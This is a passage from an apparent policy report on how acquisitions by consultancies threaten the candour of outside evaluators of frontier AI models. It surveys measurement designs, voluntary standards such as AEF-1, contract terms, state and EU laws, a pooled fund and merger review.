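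Epoch AI found that the only biological tests whose reported results outsiders could clearly understand were benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Most of the other tests rely more on expert judgement, which makes softening harder to notice.

### How researchers could measure the effect

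A recently acquired evaluator and an independent one could test the same model without seeing each other's results. A researcher would then check how many of the problems in one report also appeared in the other. On its own, this comparison could miss a loss of candour. In the earlier invented example, better detection almost offset the drop in reporting, so overall quality fell only from 45% to 42%. To detect such a small fall reliably, researchers would need about 4,300 real problems from before the takeover and as many from after it.

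It would be much easier if both evaluators gave their raw results and notes to a third party before writing anything for the developer. If candour had fallen, the acquired evaluator's notes would contain at least as many dangers as before, but more of them would be missing from its report. The independent evaluator would show no such change. About 32 findings from before the takeover and 32 from after would be enough to distinguish the example's old reporting rate of 90% from its new one of 60%. (Both estimates assume a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the change and findings that are independent of one another. Problems in the same model often aren't independent, so the real numbers would be higher.)

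This design needs twice as many scarce experts, but developers already do something similar. Two groups red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6, one of them from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A harder problem is that evaluators who know someone will read their notes may report more honestly than usual, or write less down.

**Planted flaws** would let researchers check an evaluator's report against a known answer. A developer could give evaluators a model with 20 deliberate weaknesses, such as a safeguard that fails when a request arrives in an unusual format. Ten would be easy to fix and ten would delay the release. The researchers would first check with other testers that both kinds were equally hard to find. An honest evaluator should report about as many of each. An evaluator that had become less candid would report most of the easy fixes but leave out many of the flaws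 that would delay the release. One that had only become less skilled would miss both kinds equally.

Including some models without planted flaws would help measure false alarms, which matter most when the evaluator's owner sells protection. The Swiss dental study did something similar by sending dentists a patient who needed no treatment. Evaluators would have to agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they were happening. The planted flaws would also have to be safe to create, which is easier for a faulty safeguard than for an ability to design pathogens.

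A third party could repeat a random sample of past tests on archived copies of the models, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. If the evaluator had become less candid after the takeover, the repeat tests would find more dangers that it had recorded but not reported. Reported scores might also cluster just on the safe side of thresholds, as the readings in Gujarat did. Outsiders could look for such clusters in published cards, but they would need many results, because an evaluator can report a single score near a limit candidly. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was just below the 2.8 limit, yet Anthropic treated it as too close to rule out danger.

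The third party would have to use the same budget and methods as the original evaluator. Otherwise, it might find more dangerous capabilities even if the original evaluator had reported everything it found. MCNAIR estimates that people attempting one of the Mythos 5.1 biology tasks had two to ten times the resources the model had, so a later test with more computing power might well produce a higher score.

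METR has already done something close to a re-check of a developer's reasoning, though it did not repeat another evaluator's tests. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument about automated research. METR drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences.

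A full re-check would need the developer's cooperation or a request from someone with authority over the developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report.

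## What can standards and contracts do to protect candour?

An evaluator and a developer can agree in advance who pays, who edits the report and what readers will be told about the arrangement. Nobody appears to have measured how much such terms improve AI evaluations, but we can work out which pressure each term would relieve and how a firm could comply with it and still soften a report.

Evaluators have written some of these rules themselves. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations whose funding ties Bak-Coleman traced. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, added five conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. More than 100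 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

Two research papers address many of the same issues. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out rules for auditors of frontier developers. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, recommended terms for embedded evaluators.

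All these rules are voluntary. The letter links to METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are non-profits, so we can learn little from their experience about how the standard would work at an evaluator whose parent company sells other things.

### Disclosing revenue and equity

Readers can't take a conflict of interest into account if they don't know about it. AEF-1 therefore covers whether the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory.

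Deciding what counts as a conflict is harder. Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for gaps in AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One item on the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, does not count. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. A researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR also worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the old job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

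METR disclosed the job talks itself, and that disclosure is Bak-Coleman's evidence for them. The general duty to disclose conflicts would also cover many of the cases that the specific questions miss. But the gaps in those questions still matter, because a checklist is mainly useful for making reluctant evaluators answer awkward questions, and evaluators that want to be open hardly need one.

AEF-1 also treats the developer's competitors more lightly than the developer itself. It requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but according to Bak-Coleman it does not expressly forbid a competitor from having such control. A competitor's shareholding only has to be disclosed. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though there is no public sign that Anthropic has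 any control over it. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Readers would learn very little from a consultancy's bare statement that it has commercial ties to the developer. They would need to know how much the developer pays the evaluation unit, what share of the unit's income that is, and how much the whole firm earns from the developer and from installing the developer's models elsewhere. On the rough figures used earlier, Anthropic's minimum payment would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue but could be more than half of its evaluators' income, so a firm that disclosed only the first percentage would appear to have almost no conflict of interest.

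Even full disclosure of an evaluator's ties works only if somebody acts on it. The developer already knows about the ties when it chooses the evaluator, and the public can't choose a different one.

### Payment that does not depend on results

The Forum's letter says embedded evaluators should accept no payment or other reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings", which rules out a bonus for clearing a model. But few developers would put such a bonus in writing, because the prospect of another contract has much the same effect.

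The letter also tries to address this by calling for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report. A contract could provide some of this by guaranteeing fees. In the earlier invented example, a harsh report cost the evaluator $1 million on average, while softening it cost an average of $500,000. If the contract guaranteed $4 million of the $5 million in future work whatever the evaluator found, a harsh report would cost only $200,000 on average, which is less than the cost of softening it.

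A multi-year contract with guaranteed fees protects an evaluator's candour less as it nears its end, because by the final year most of the money at stake is in the renewal. It also gives much less protection to an evaluator owned by a consultancy, since the guarantee doesn't cover the parent's other business with the developer. To remove the link between findings and income altogether, someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a step towards this, a common fund that developers would pay into.

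Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will take payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce still needs OpenAI's permission to return, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Before the first evaluation begins, a developer could reduce that dependence by promising the evaluator access to its next two or three models. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not addressing the incentive that future access creates.

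### Editorial control and redaction

The dispute of autumn 2026 was about who controls publication, and an evaluator with secure funding can still lack the right to publish. Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the developer sees the report first and has a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator keeps editorial control, so the developer can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The Forum's letter would put a time limit on redaction and allow it only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

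In a biological evaluation, the last two categories could cover most of the evidence. Before testing starts, an evaluator could agree with the developer on wording that gives the result without the method. For example, the evaluator might state how many of the steps in making a pathogen the model completed correctly, without naming the pathogen or the steps.

Transluce's contract with OpenAI departs far from these models. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe almost anything Transluce learns on site. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the contract forbids it to publish any results about such models. If Transluce found its most serious problem in an internal model, it could not mention the problem in public, despite its editorial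 control.

Under the contract, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. Brundage and colleagues similarly want boards, and in some cases regulators, to see the unredacted report. Such reporting makes it harder for executives to suppress a finding, but does less for the public, who have to trust the committee to act.

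Developers may also want time to fix a problem before anyone reads about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that allowing this time is one of seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a safeguard, which attackers could exploit once they read about it, but less so for a finding that a model has a dangerous ability, if the developer means to release the model before the finding is published. A contract could allow, say, 30 days for repairs but require publication before the model's release if the release comes sooner.

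### A statement when redactions matter

A reader who sees a redacted paragraph can't tell whether it contained a trade secret or the main evidence. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to say whether redactions are material to the report's conclusions. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, and it will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

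A developer has little excuse for refusing to let an evaluator state that a redaction was material, since this takes little effort and gives away no secrets. METR used a similar right in its November report on Anthropic. But readers learn from such a statement only that they should trust the conclusion less, not in which direction it might be wrong. An evaluator that wants to please its client can also decide that a redaction wasn't material.

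A statement about redactions would not reveal a finding that the evaluator softened before the developer saw it. The studies of audit fees suggested that commercial ties affect minor wording more than stark verdicts, so requiring a verdict may help. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. If the developer claims that its safeguards stop novices from getting useful help with a known weapon, the evaluator has to say whether that is true and can't just call the model's help "limited". The developer could respond by making only claims it was sure of, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria as well.

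### A wall between evaluation and sales

The terms described so far restrain the developer. A consultancy also needs to protect its evaluators from their own colleagues, but the Forum does not ask for a barrier between them in its letter. Charnock and colleagues mention physically separating evaluators from a developer's unrelated operations, but their purpose is to protect the developer's secrets.

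An internal wall would prevent the managers who sell a developer's models from reading or commenting on an evaluation before publication. It would also need to prevent them from influencing the evaluators' pay and promotion. A rule against sharing drafts achieves very little if the head of evaluation reports to the executive in charge of the Anthropic partnership. Deloitte could adapt the procedures that protect the independence of its audits.

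A complete information barrier would prevent evaluators from consulting colleagues who install AI for businesses, and access to those colleagues is one benefit of having a large owner. The firm could let these colleagues advise the evaluators on how customers set up their systems, but bar the evaluators from sharing their findings in return.

Evaluators behind an information barrier still know who employs them. Accenture publicly announced its partnership with Anthropic, so its evaluators will know that a damaging report could hurt their colleagues. An outsider would also struggle to check whether the barrier worked. The firm could log everyone who opened or edited a draft and let an outside reviewer inspect the log, which would at least show whether a sales manager had commented on the draft.

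### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator who hopes to join the developer has a reason to be agreeable, and one who has just left it may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods for its four partners.

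Charnock and colleagues list such periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property, along with vetting staff and supervising evaluators' activity. A period with that purpose might stop an evaluator from joining the developer's competitor but leave them free to join the developer itself. To protect candour, it should stop them from joining the developer but leave them free to join a competitor.

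Requiring evaluators to wait a year between jobs would burden a very small pool of experts, and a virologist facing that wait might avoid evaluation altogether. California, where many developers are based, also voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, which limits what contracts can require there. A lighter rule would let people change jobs but require them to leave an evaluation as soon as they start job talks.

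Neither rule would cover a move within a consultancy. An evaluator at Accenture could transfer to the team that deploys Claude without changing employer, so the firm would need its own waiting period for such transfers.

### Rotating the evaluators

Rotating staff addresses the risk that evaluators stay too long with one client, which cooling-off periods don't cover. The study of factory audits suggested that familiarity can make inspectors lenient. Financial auditors already rotate the partners who lead an audit. The Forum's letter has no rule on rotation. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, which makes familiarity more likely unless the staff change.

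Replacing a whole team at once would lose what it had learned about the developer's systems. A team of three could replace one member a year, so that two always had at least a year's experience. A firm with twenty suitable people could manage this, but a biological evaluator with three virologists would have nobody to rotate in.

Rotation also works badly with another common contract term, the developer's right to approve the evaluator's staff. OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If other developers insist on the same right, each rotation will give them another chance to turn away a critic. It would be harder to do this quietly if developers had to give written reasons and the evaluator could publish the number of refusals.

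### Several evaluators for each risk

A second evaluator raises the chance that someone will notice a softened finding. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas" and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. A developer could meet the first request by hiring one organisation for each risk, but then no organisation would check another's findings. OpenAI's four partners have different assignments, so their reports may overlap little.

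The field has too few specialists to repeat every test, but repeating some could provide much of the benefit. Suppose a second team repeats a random fifth of the first team's tests, and the first team doesn't know which. If the second team finds and reports a softened problem half the time when it repeats the relevant test, it has a 10% chance of exposing any given one. In the earlier example, the chance of discovery was 5%, and softening stopped being worthwhile at 10%. The repeat tests would raise the chance to nearly 15%.

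More evaluators also give a developer more reports to choose from. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent developers from picking the most favourable one. At a minimum, the developer would have to name every evaluator it hired to assess a risk before seeing any results, and each evaluator would need the right to publish its findings.

### What developers want to keep flexible

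The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, is much less prescriptive. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes what its members do or are considering, without telling them what to do. The report lists "independence of judgment" among the features of good assessments, and says that assessors who review safety arguments need enough independence to challenge a developer's assumptions. But it supports outside assessments only "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and leaves their timing and depth to the developer.

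There is a reasonable case for this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can do such evaluations rigorously and securely, and that no technical standards yet exist for them. A strict ban on commercial ties could exclude the only team with the necessary chemistry expertise. Commissioning a full outside assessment of a model far below any dangerous threshold may also be wasteful.

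None of this is a reason to let a developer drop an evaluator after a harsh report. A developer can choose when to test and still follow fixed rules on publication, and one that can't find an evaluator without commercial ties can still disclose them. Some developers have moved in that direction. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for instance, OpenAI said it was sharing more about the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

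### When a consultancy buys an evaluator mid-contract

Suppose a specialist evaluator has a one-year contract to work inside a developer. In the fifth month it agrees to a takeover by a large consultancy, and the deal closes two months later. The consultancy has a joint business with the developer and also installs its models for other companies. The existing rules would probably apply as follows:

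| After the takeover | Must the evaluator disclose it? | Would any rule bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new owner has a joint business with the developer | Yes, as a potential conflict | Probably the Forum's letter, if the business is "significant" |
| The new owner earns fees from other companies for installing the developer's models | Probably | Unclear, because the developer doesn't pay those fees |
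| Evaluators' bonuses depend on the new owner's total sales | Probably | No, because the bonuses don't depend on findings |
| An evaluator transfers to the team selling the developer's models | AEF-1's employment question would miss it | No |
| The new owner's lawyers soften the report | Unclear | No, because the evaluator still has editorial control |

The letter, which the Forum published on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, comes closest to stopping the arrangement. It says embedded evaluation organisations should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, which on a plain reading would rule Accenture out. But the letter doesn't define "significant", and a consultancy could say that its business with developers was tiny beside its total revenue. It could also argue that the "evaluation organization" was the unit it had bought, which had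 no other business. The evaluators who signed would gain from a rule that excluded their largest commercial competitors, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Editorial control belongs to the evaluator, but after the takeover the consultancy owns the evaluator. A clause that barred only the developer from editing the report would still let the consultancy rewrite it. The contract could close this gap by giving editorial control to the named scientists who did the work and letting any of them publish a dissent.

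The two months before the deal closes are also awkward, because the evaluator is still formally independent but its staff know who their next employer will be. Faculty was in this position from January to March 2026. An agreed takeover is much like a job offer to the whole team, and AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment would not cover either.

No current standard appears to have an explicit rule for when an evaluator changes owner. The Forum's letter has none. Brundage and colleagues come close in saying that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. They have changes to AI systems in mind, but an evaluator's declaration of independence could lapse in the same way when someone buys the evaluator. They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, which could require a firm to reapply after a sale.

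A change-of-owner clause in the contract could take effect sooner. It would require the evaluator to make new conflict disclosures on the day the deal became public, and to deposit a copy of all raw results with a third party before the deal closed. Because takeover talks are usually secret, the evaluator would also have to identify afterwards any report it had written during them.

Commercial contracts often let a client cancel if its supplier changes owners. In an evaluation contract, that right would give the developer a respectable excuse to end a test that was going badly for it. A contract that includes the right should also let the evaluator publish what it found before the cancellation.

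## What can law and public funding do?

Voluntary standards and contracts bind only the companies that accept them. A law can impose terms that a developer would refuse, and public money or a compulsory levy can pay evaluators without letting the developer choose them. American states and the European Union have written several rules on evaluator independence, but nobody has yet set up a fund to pay evaluators this way.

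### Illinois will require audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, the state's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to test any models. An audit could therefore consist of reviewing documents and interviewing managers, without involving a virologist. The developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law's independence rules apply only to the auditor, so Accenture could keep evaluating Anthropic's models however strict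 those rules turned out to be.

Rules on auditor independence would matter if Accenture also wanted to be the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and can't make payment depend on the results. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the rule as excluding any financial interest between developer and auditor except payment for the audit. On that reading, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

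But accountants usually take "financial interest" to mean shares and loans, and have separate rules for business relationships. If Illinois courts read the phrase that way, Accenture could earn billions from installing Claude and still audit Anthropic, provided neither owned a stake in the other. The words "in the other party" seem to fit this narrower reading better.

The auditor's report must also cover the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. The requirement does not mention the firm's own conflicts, so a consultancy could disclose an evaluator's shares in the developer without disclosing its own income from the developer's models.

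The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. It must keep the full version, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The penalty for a first violation is also small, at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer that has to hire an auditor.

### California has one loose rule and one strict one

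In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent testing and auditing, as CIO Dive reported. The first, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organisations, bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. A state agency has until 2028 to decide who qualifies.

According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The applicant can accept market-rate payment from that company if the amount doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture would probably pass, since Anthropic doesn't manage it and Accenture could switch to another developer's models. But the agency must also consider how applicants manage their financial relationships, so it could adopt a stricter test.

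No developer has to use one of these organisations. The main incentive is that a court hearing a claim for harm can treat an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. In one earlier version of the bill, certification would have been a defence against liability, and in a later draft it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either provision would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a developer. The final law gives developers less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire one at all.

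SB 813 also comes closer to a rule on takeovers than the voluntary standards do. Each year, a designated organisation must report any change in its governance policies or funding that affects its independence. However, an evaluator sold just after filing its report might not have to disclose the sale for almost a year.

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter but covers less. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Because the law names business relationships, Accenture would probably have to turn down such an audit of Anthropic. But the law would usually not cover a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because such a test does not measure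 a company's compliance.

AB 1405 also fills some gaps in the voluntary standards. It bars people from discussing a job with a company while auditing it. The METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment if the law had covered that assessment. The law also bars audit firms from punishing employees who take concerns about the firm's own violations to the state's attorney general, which could protect evaluators at a consultancy whose sales managers had interfered with a report.

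Licensed accounting firms satisfy the independence rules differently, by following their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This exemption could help Deloitte but not Accenture, which isn't an accounting firm, although both earn money by helping companies use Claude. Exempt firms must still follow the accounting profession's strict independence rules, but the board that enforces those rules has no particular knowledge of AI.

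### Other laws, bills and pledges

Kalkar and colleagues list several other American measures. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 to set up a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations. Companies verified by these organisations can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill would license only organisations that are independent of the AI industry as a whole, and the state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lost this independence. This independence requirement is the clearest obstacle to a consultancy that sells several developers' models.

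The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the organisations that carry it out. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Small evaluators might welcome this, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits is one of the main reasons financial auditors stay strict with important clients, and the draft would remove much of that fear for licensed evaluators.

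Anthropic also proposed a federal rule in June. Under it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts "with respect to the individuals involved in conducting the review". A consultancy could meet that test by choosing evaluators with no personal ties to the developer, even if its other staff earned a lot from the developer's products. The proposal is otherwise strong, because evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, say whether the redactions were appropriate, and be largely free to publish their concerns.

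In late September, six AI companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Anthropic mentioned the pledge to use independent evaluators in the same announcement that named Accenture as one of its evaluators, so it presumably considers Accenture independent.

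The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with dangerous-capability evaluation than any of the state laws. Signing is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. A firm as large as Accenture could probably meet this requirement too, because Anthropic provides such a small share of its income.

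Appendix 3.5 lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could become more important as larger firms buy evaluators. If the few qualified biologists moved to other work, a developer could truthfully say that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

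| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Could Accenture assess Anthropic under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Unclear, depends on the meaning of "financial interest" |
| California SB 813 | Law, criteria due by 2028, voluntary | Probably |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | Probably not, but covers only audits of legal compliance |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, voluntary pilot | Unclear, depends on how the state selects organisations |
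| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Probably not |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | Unclear, depends on the licensing rules |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Apparently yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to developers that signed | Probably |

Most of these rules are about whether the evaluator depends on the developer. That test makes sense for a small specialist, but it misses a large firm that doesn't need the developer's money yet would lose sales if the developer's models looked unsafe.

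### Banning or separating the other business

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

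Such a ban would stop Accenture from advising Anthropic on how to fix the safeguards it tests. But it would not address Accenture's larger conflict of interest, because most of the firm's Claude work is presumably for other companies. To address that, lawmakers would have to go beyond Sarbanes–Oxley and ban evaluators and their owners from installing or reselling the developer's models for anyone. The rule that Ernst & Young broke through its PeopleSoft business is a better precedent for this than Sarbanes–Oxley.

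A ban that broad would exclude most large consultancies, or make them choose between evaluating a developer and selling its models. Accenture would almost certainly choose sales, which are worth more. It might then sell Faculty's evaluators or move them to other work, which would end the conflict of interest, but the public would lose some expertise. Accenture itself came from a similar split in 2000, when the consulting arm of Andersen separated from the auditor, which was later disgraced over Enron.

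Britain chose a milder remedy in 2020, when its accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business by 2024. Each firm keeps its consultants, but its audit practice has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent members, and audit partners' pay has to reflect the profits of auditing, not consulting.

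If Accenture did the same, Faculty's evaluators would answer to a separate board, and nobody who worked on their reports would earn a bonus from Claude sales. Evaluators could still use the firm's computing power and lawyers. Like the internal wall described earlier, separation would weaken the pressure on them without removing it. A regulator could check the separation fairly easily because pay and profits leave records, unlike private conversations. It is too early to tell how much the British reform has improved audits.

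### Following the money through a pooled fund

Neither remedy changes who hires the evaluator. A pooled fund would, and in November Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed plan for one, in which the money would move as follows:

1. A law obliges companies to pay a fee in advance. The fee is on a sliding scale that reflects how much testing their models need and how complex it is.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Developers and evaluators have no role in governing it, and a public body approves its budget.
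3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: assessments; a reserve for repeat tests and incidents; shared methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and running costs.
4. Evaluators bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. An independent committee oversees the choice. It first rules out bidders without the necessary expertise, security or staff, and compares prices only among the rest. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't choose its own.
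5. The administrator pays in stages, as the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report. It pays the same whatever the result, and doesn't need to see the findings.

The evaluator also lists in its plan the access it needs. If the developer refuses, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer can't pass the evaluation by withholding information.

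This would remove most of a small specialist's reason to soften a report. In the earlier invented example, a harsh report cost the evaluator an average of $1 million in lost work. Under the fund it would cost almost nothing, because the developer would no longer decide whether to hire the evaluator again or what access to give it. The reserve would also pay for repeat tests, which would make softening a report riskier. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that such changes can work.

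If the fund paid for evaluations, a large consultancy would still have most of its financial reasons to avoid a harsh report. In the earlier example, such a report cost it an average of $30 million, made up of $10 million in lost business with the developer and $20 million in other lost sales. If evaluation fees had made up $200 million of its $500 million in business with the developer, having the fund pay them would reduce the $10 million loss to $6 million. The total would fall to $26 million, a drop of about 13%.

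A pooled fund needs a ban, a separation rule, or a committee that treats sales by an evaluator's owner as a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues want the committee to consider conflicts of interest, but do not discuss an evaluator whose owner installs the developer's models at other companies.

The existing models they cite are less ambitious than their plan. American listed companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the fee funds the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own. Drug companies pay fees towards the US regulator's reviews of their trials, but government staff do the reviewing. The nearest equivalent is probably in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a bank at the bank's expense. But it does this when it has a particular concern, not for every new product.

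In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign rating agencies to complex financial products so that sellers couldn't shop for a good rating. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the system was never created. Developers could start a fund without waiting for Congress. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add money.

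For assignment to work, the committee also needs several evaluators to choose from. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, and one belongs to a consultancy with a conflict of interest, the committee has to choose the other.

### Testing by government

A government body could test models for dangerous capabilities itself. It doesn't compete for developers' fees or have a deployment business to protect, and its staff can work with classified material. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models. According to Latham & Watkins, a presidential order in June 2026 also set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

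The main weakness of voluntary testing is that a public body that needs the developer's permission can lose access after a harsh report, just as METR can. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

Governments also struggle to hire, because they usually pay less than developers and recruit more slowly. They often use contractors such as Deloitte instead, which can reintroduce the conflict of interest they were trying to avoid.

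Political control is harder to fix. A government that wants its AI industry to beat another country's may not welcome a finding that delays a release, and a change of government can change what the testers look for. The American centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and focused its mission more on national security and competitiveness.

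Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that licenses evaluators might be better off outside government, to protect it from political shifts and limits on pay. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. But non-profit status gives only partial protection if political appointees choose who runs the body. The PCAOB is itself a non-profit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its board, removed its chair in 2021.

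### Could merger review stop a takeover?

Competition authorities can block takeovers, but most of these deals are too small or of the wrong kind. In the United States, companies generally don't have to notify the authorities of a deal worth less than $133.9 million, the threshold for 2026. Dreadnode's reported price of $95 million is below that. The authorities can still investigate smaller deals, but may not hear about them until afterwards.

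Even for a larger deal, competition authorities would have to show that it might substantially reduce competition. When a consultancy buys its first evaluator, the number of evaluators stays the same. An authority could argue that quality would suffer, since competition law covers quality as well as price. But it would have to link the decline to weaker competition, not just to a conflict of interest. It would have a better case against a developer that bought a specialist its competitors relied on. OpenAI's possible purchase of Trail of Bits would raise this concern if other developers could no longer get comparable testing.

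National security law may be more useful. Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers parts of the AI industry, has no minimum deal size, and lets ministers attach conditions to a sale. Ministers could in principle require a buyer to keep an evaluation team running. But they would have to justify the condition on national security grounds, which is easier if the team tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons than if it checks business software.

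A licensing body could act on any takeover without these difficulties by suspending the evaluator's licence from the day of the sale until it had examined the new owner's business. That wouldn't stop the sale, but an evaluator that might lose its licence would be worth less to a buyer with serious conflicts of interest.

### The cost of regulation, and who can bear it

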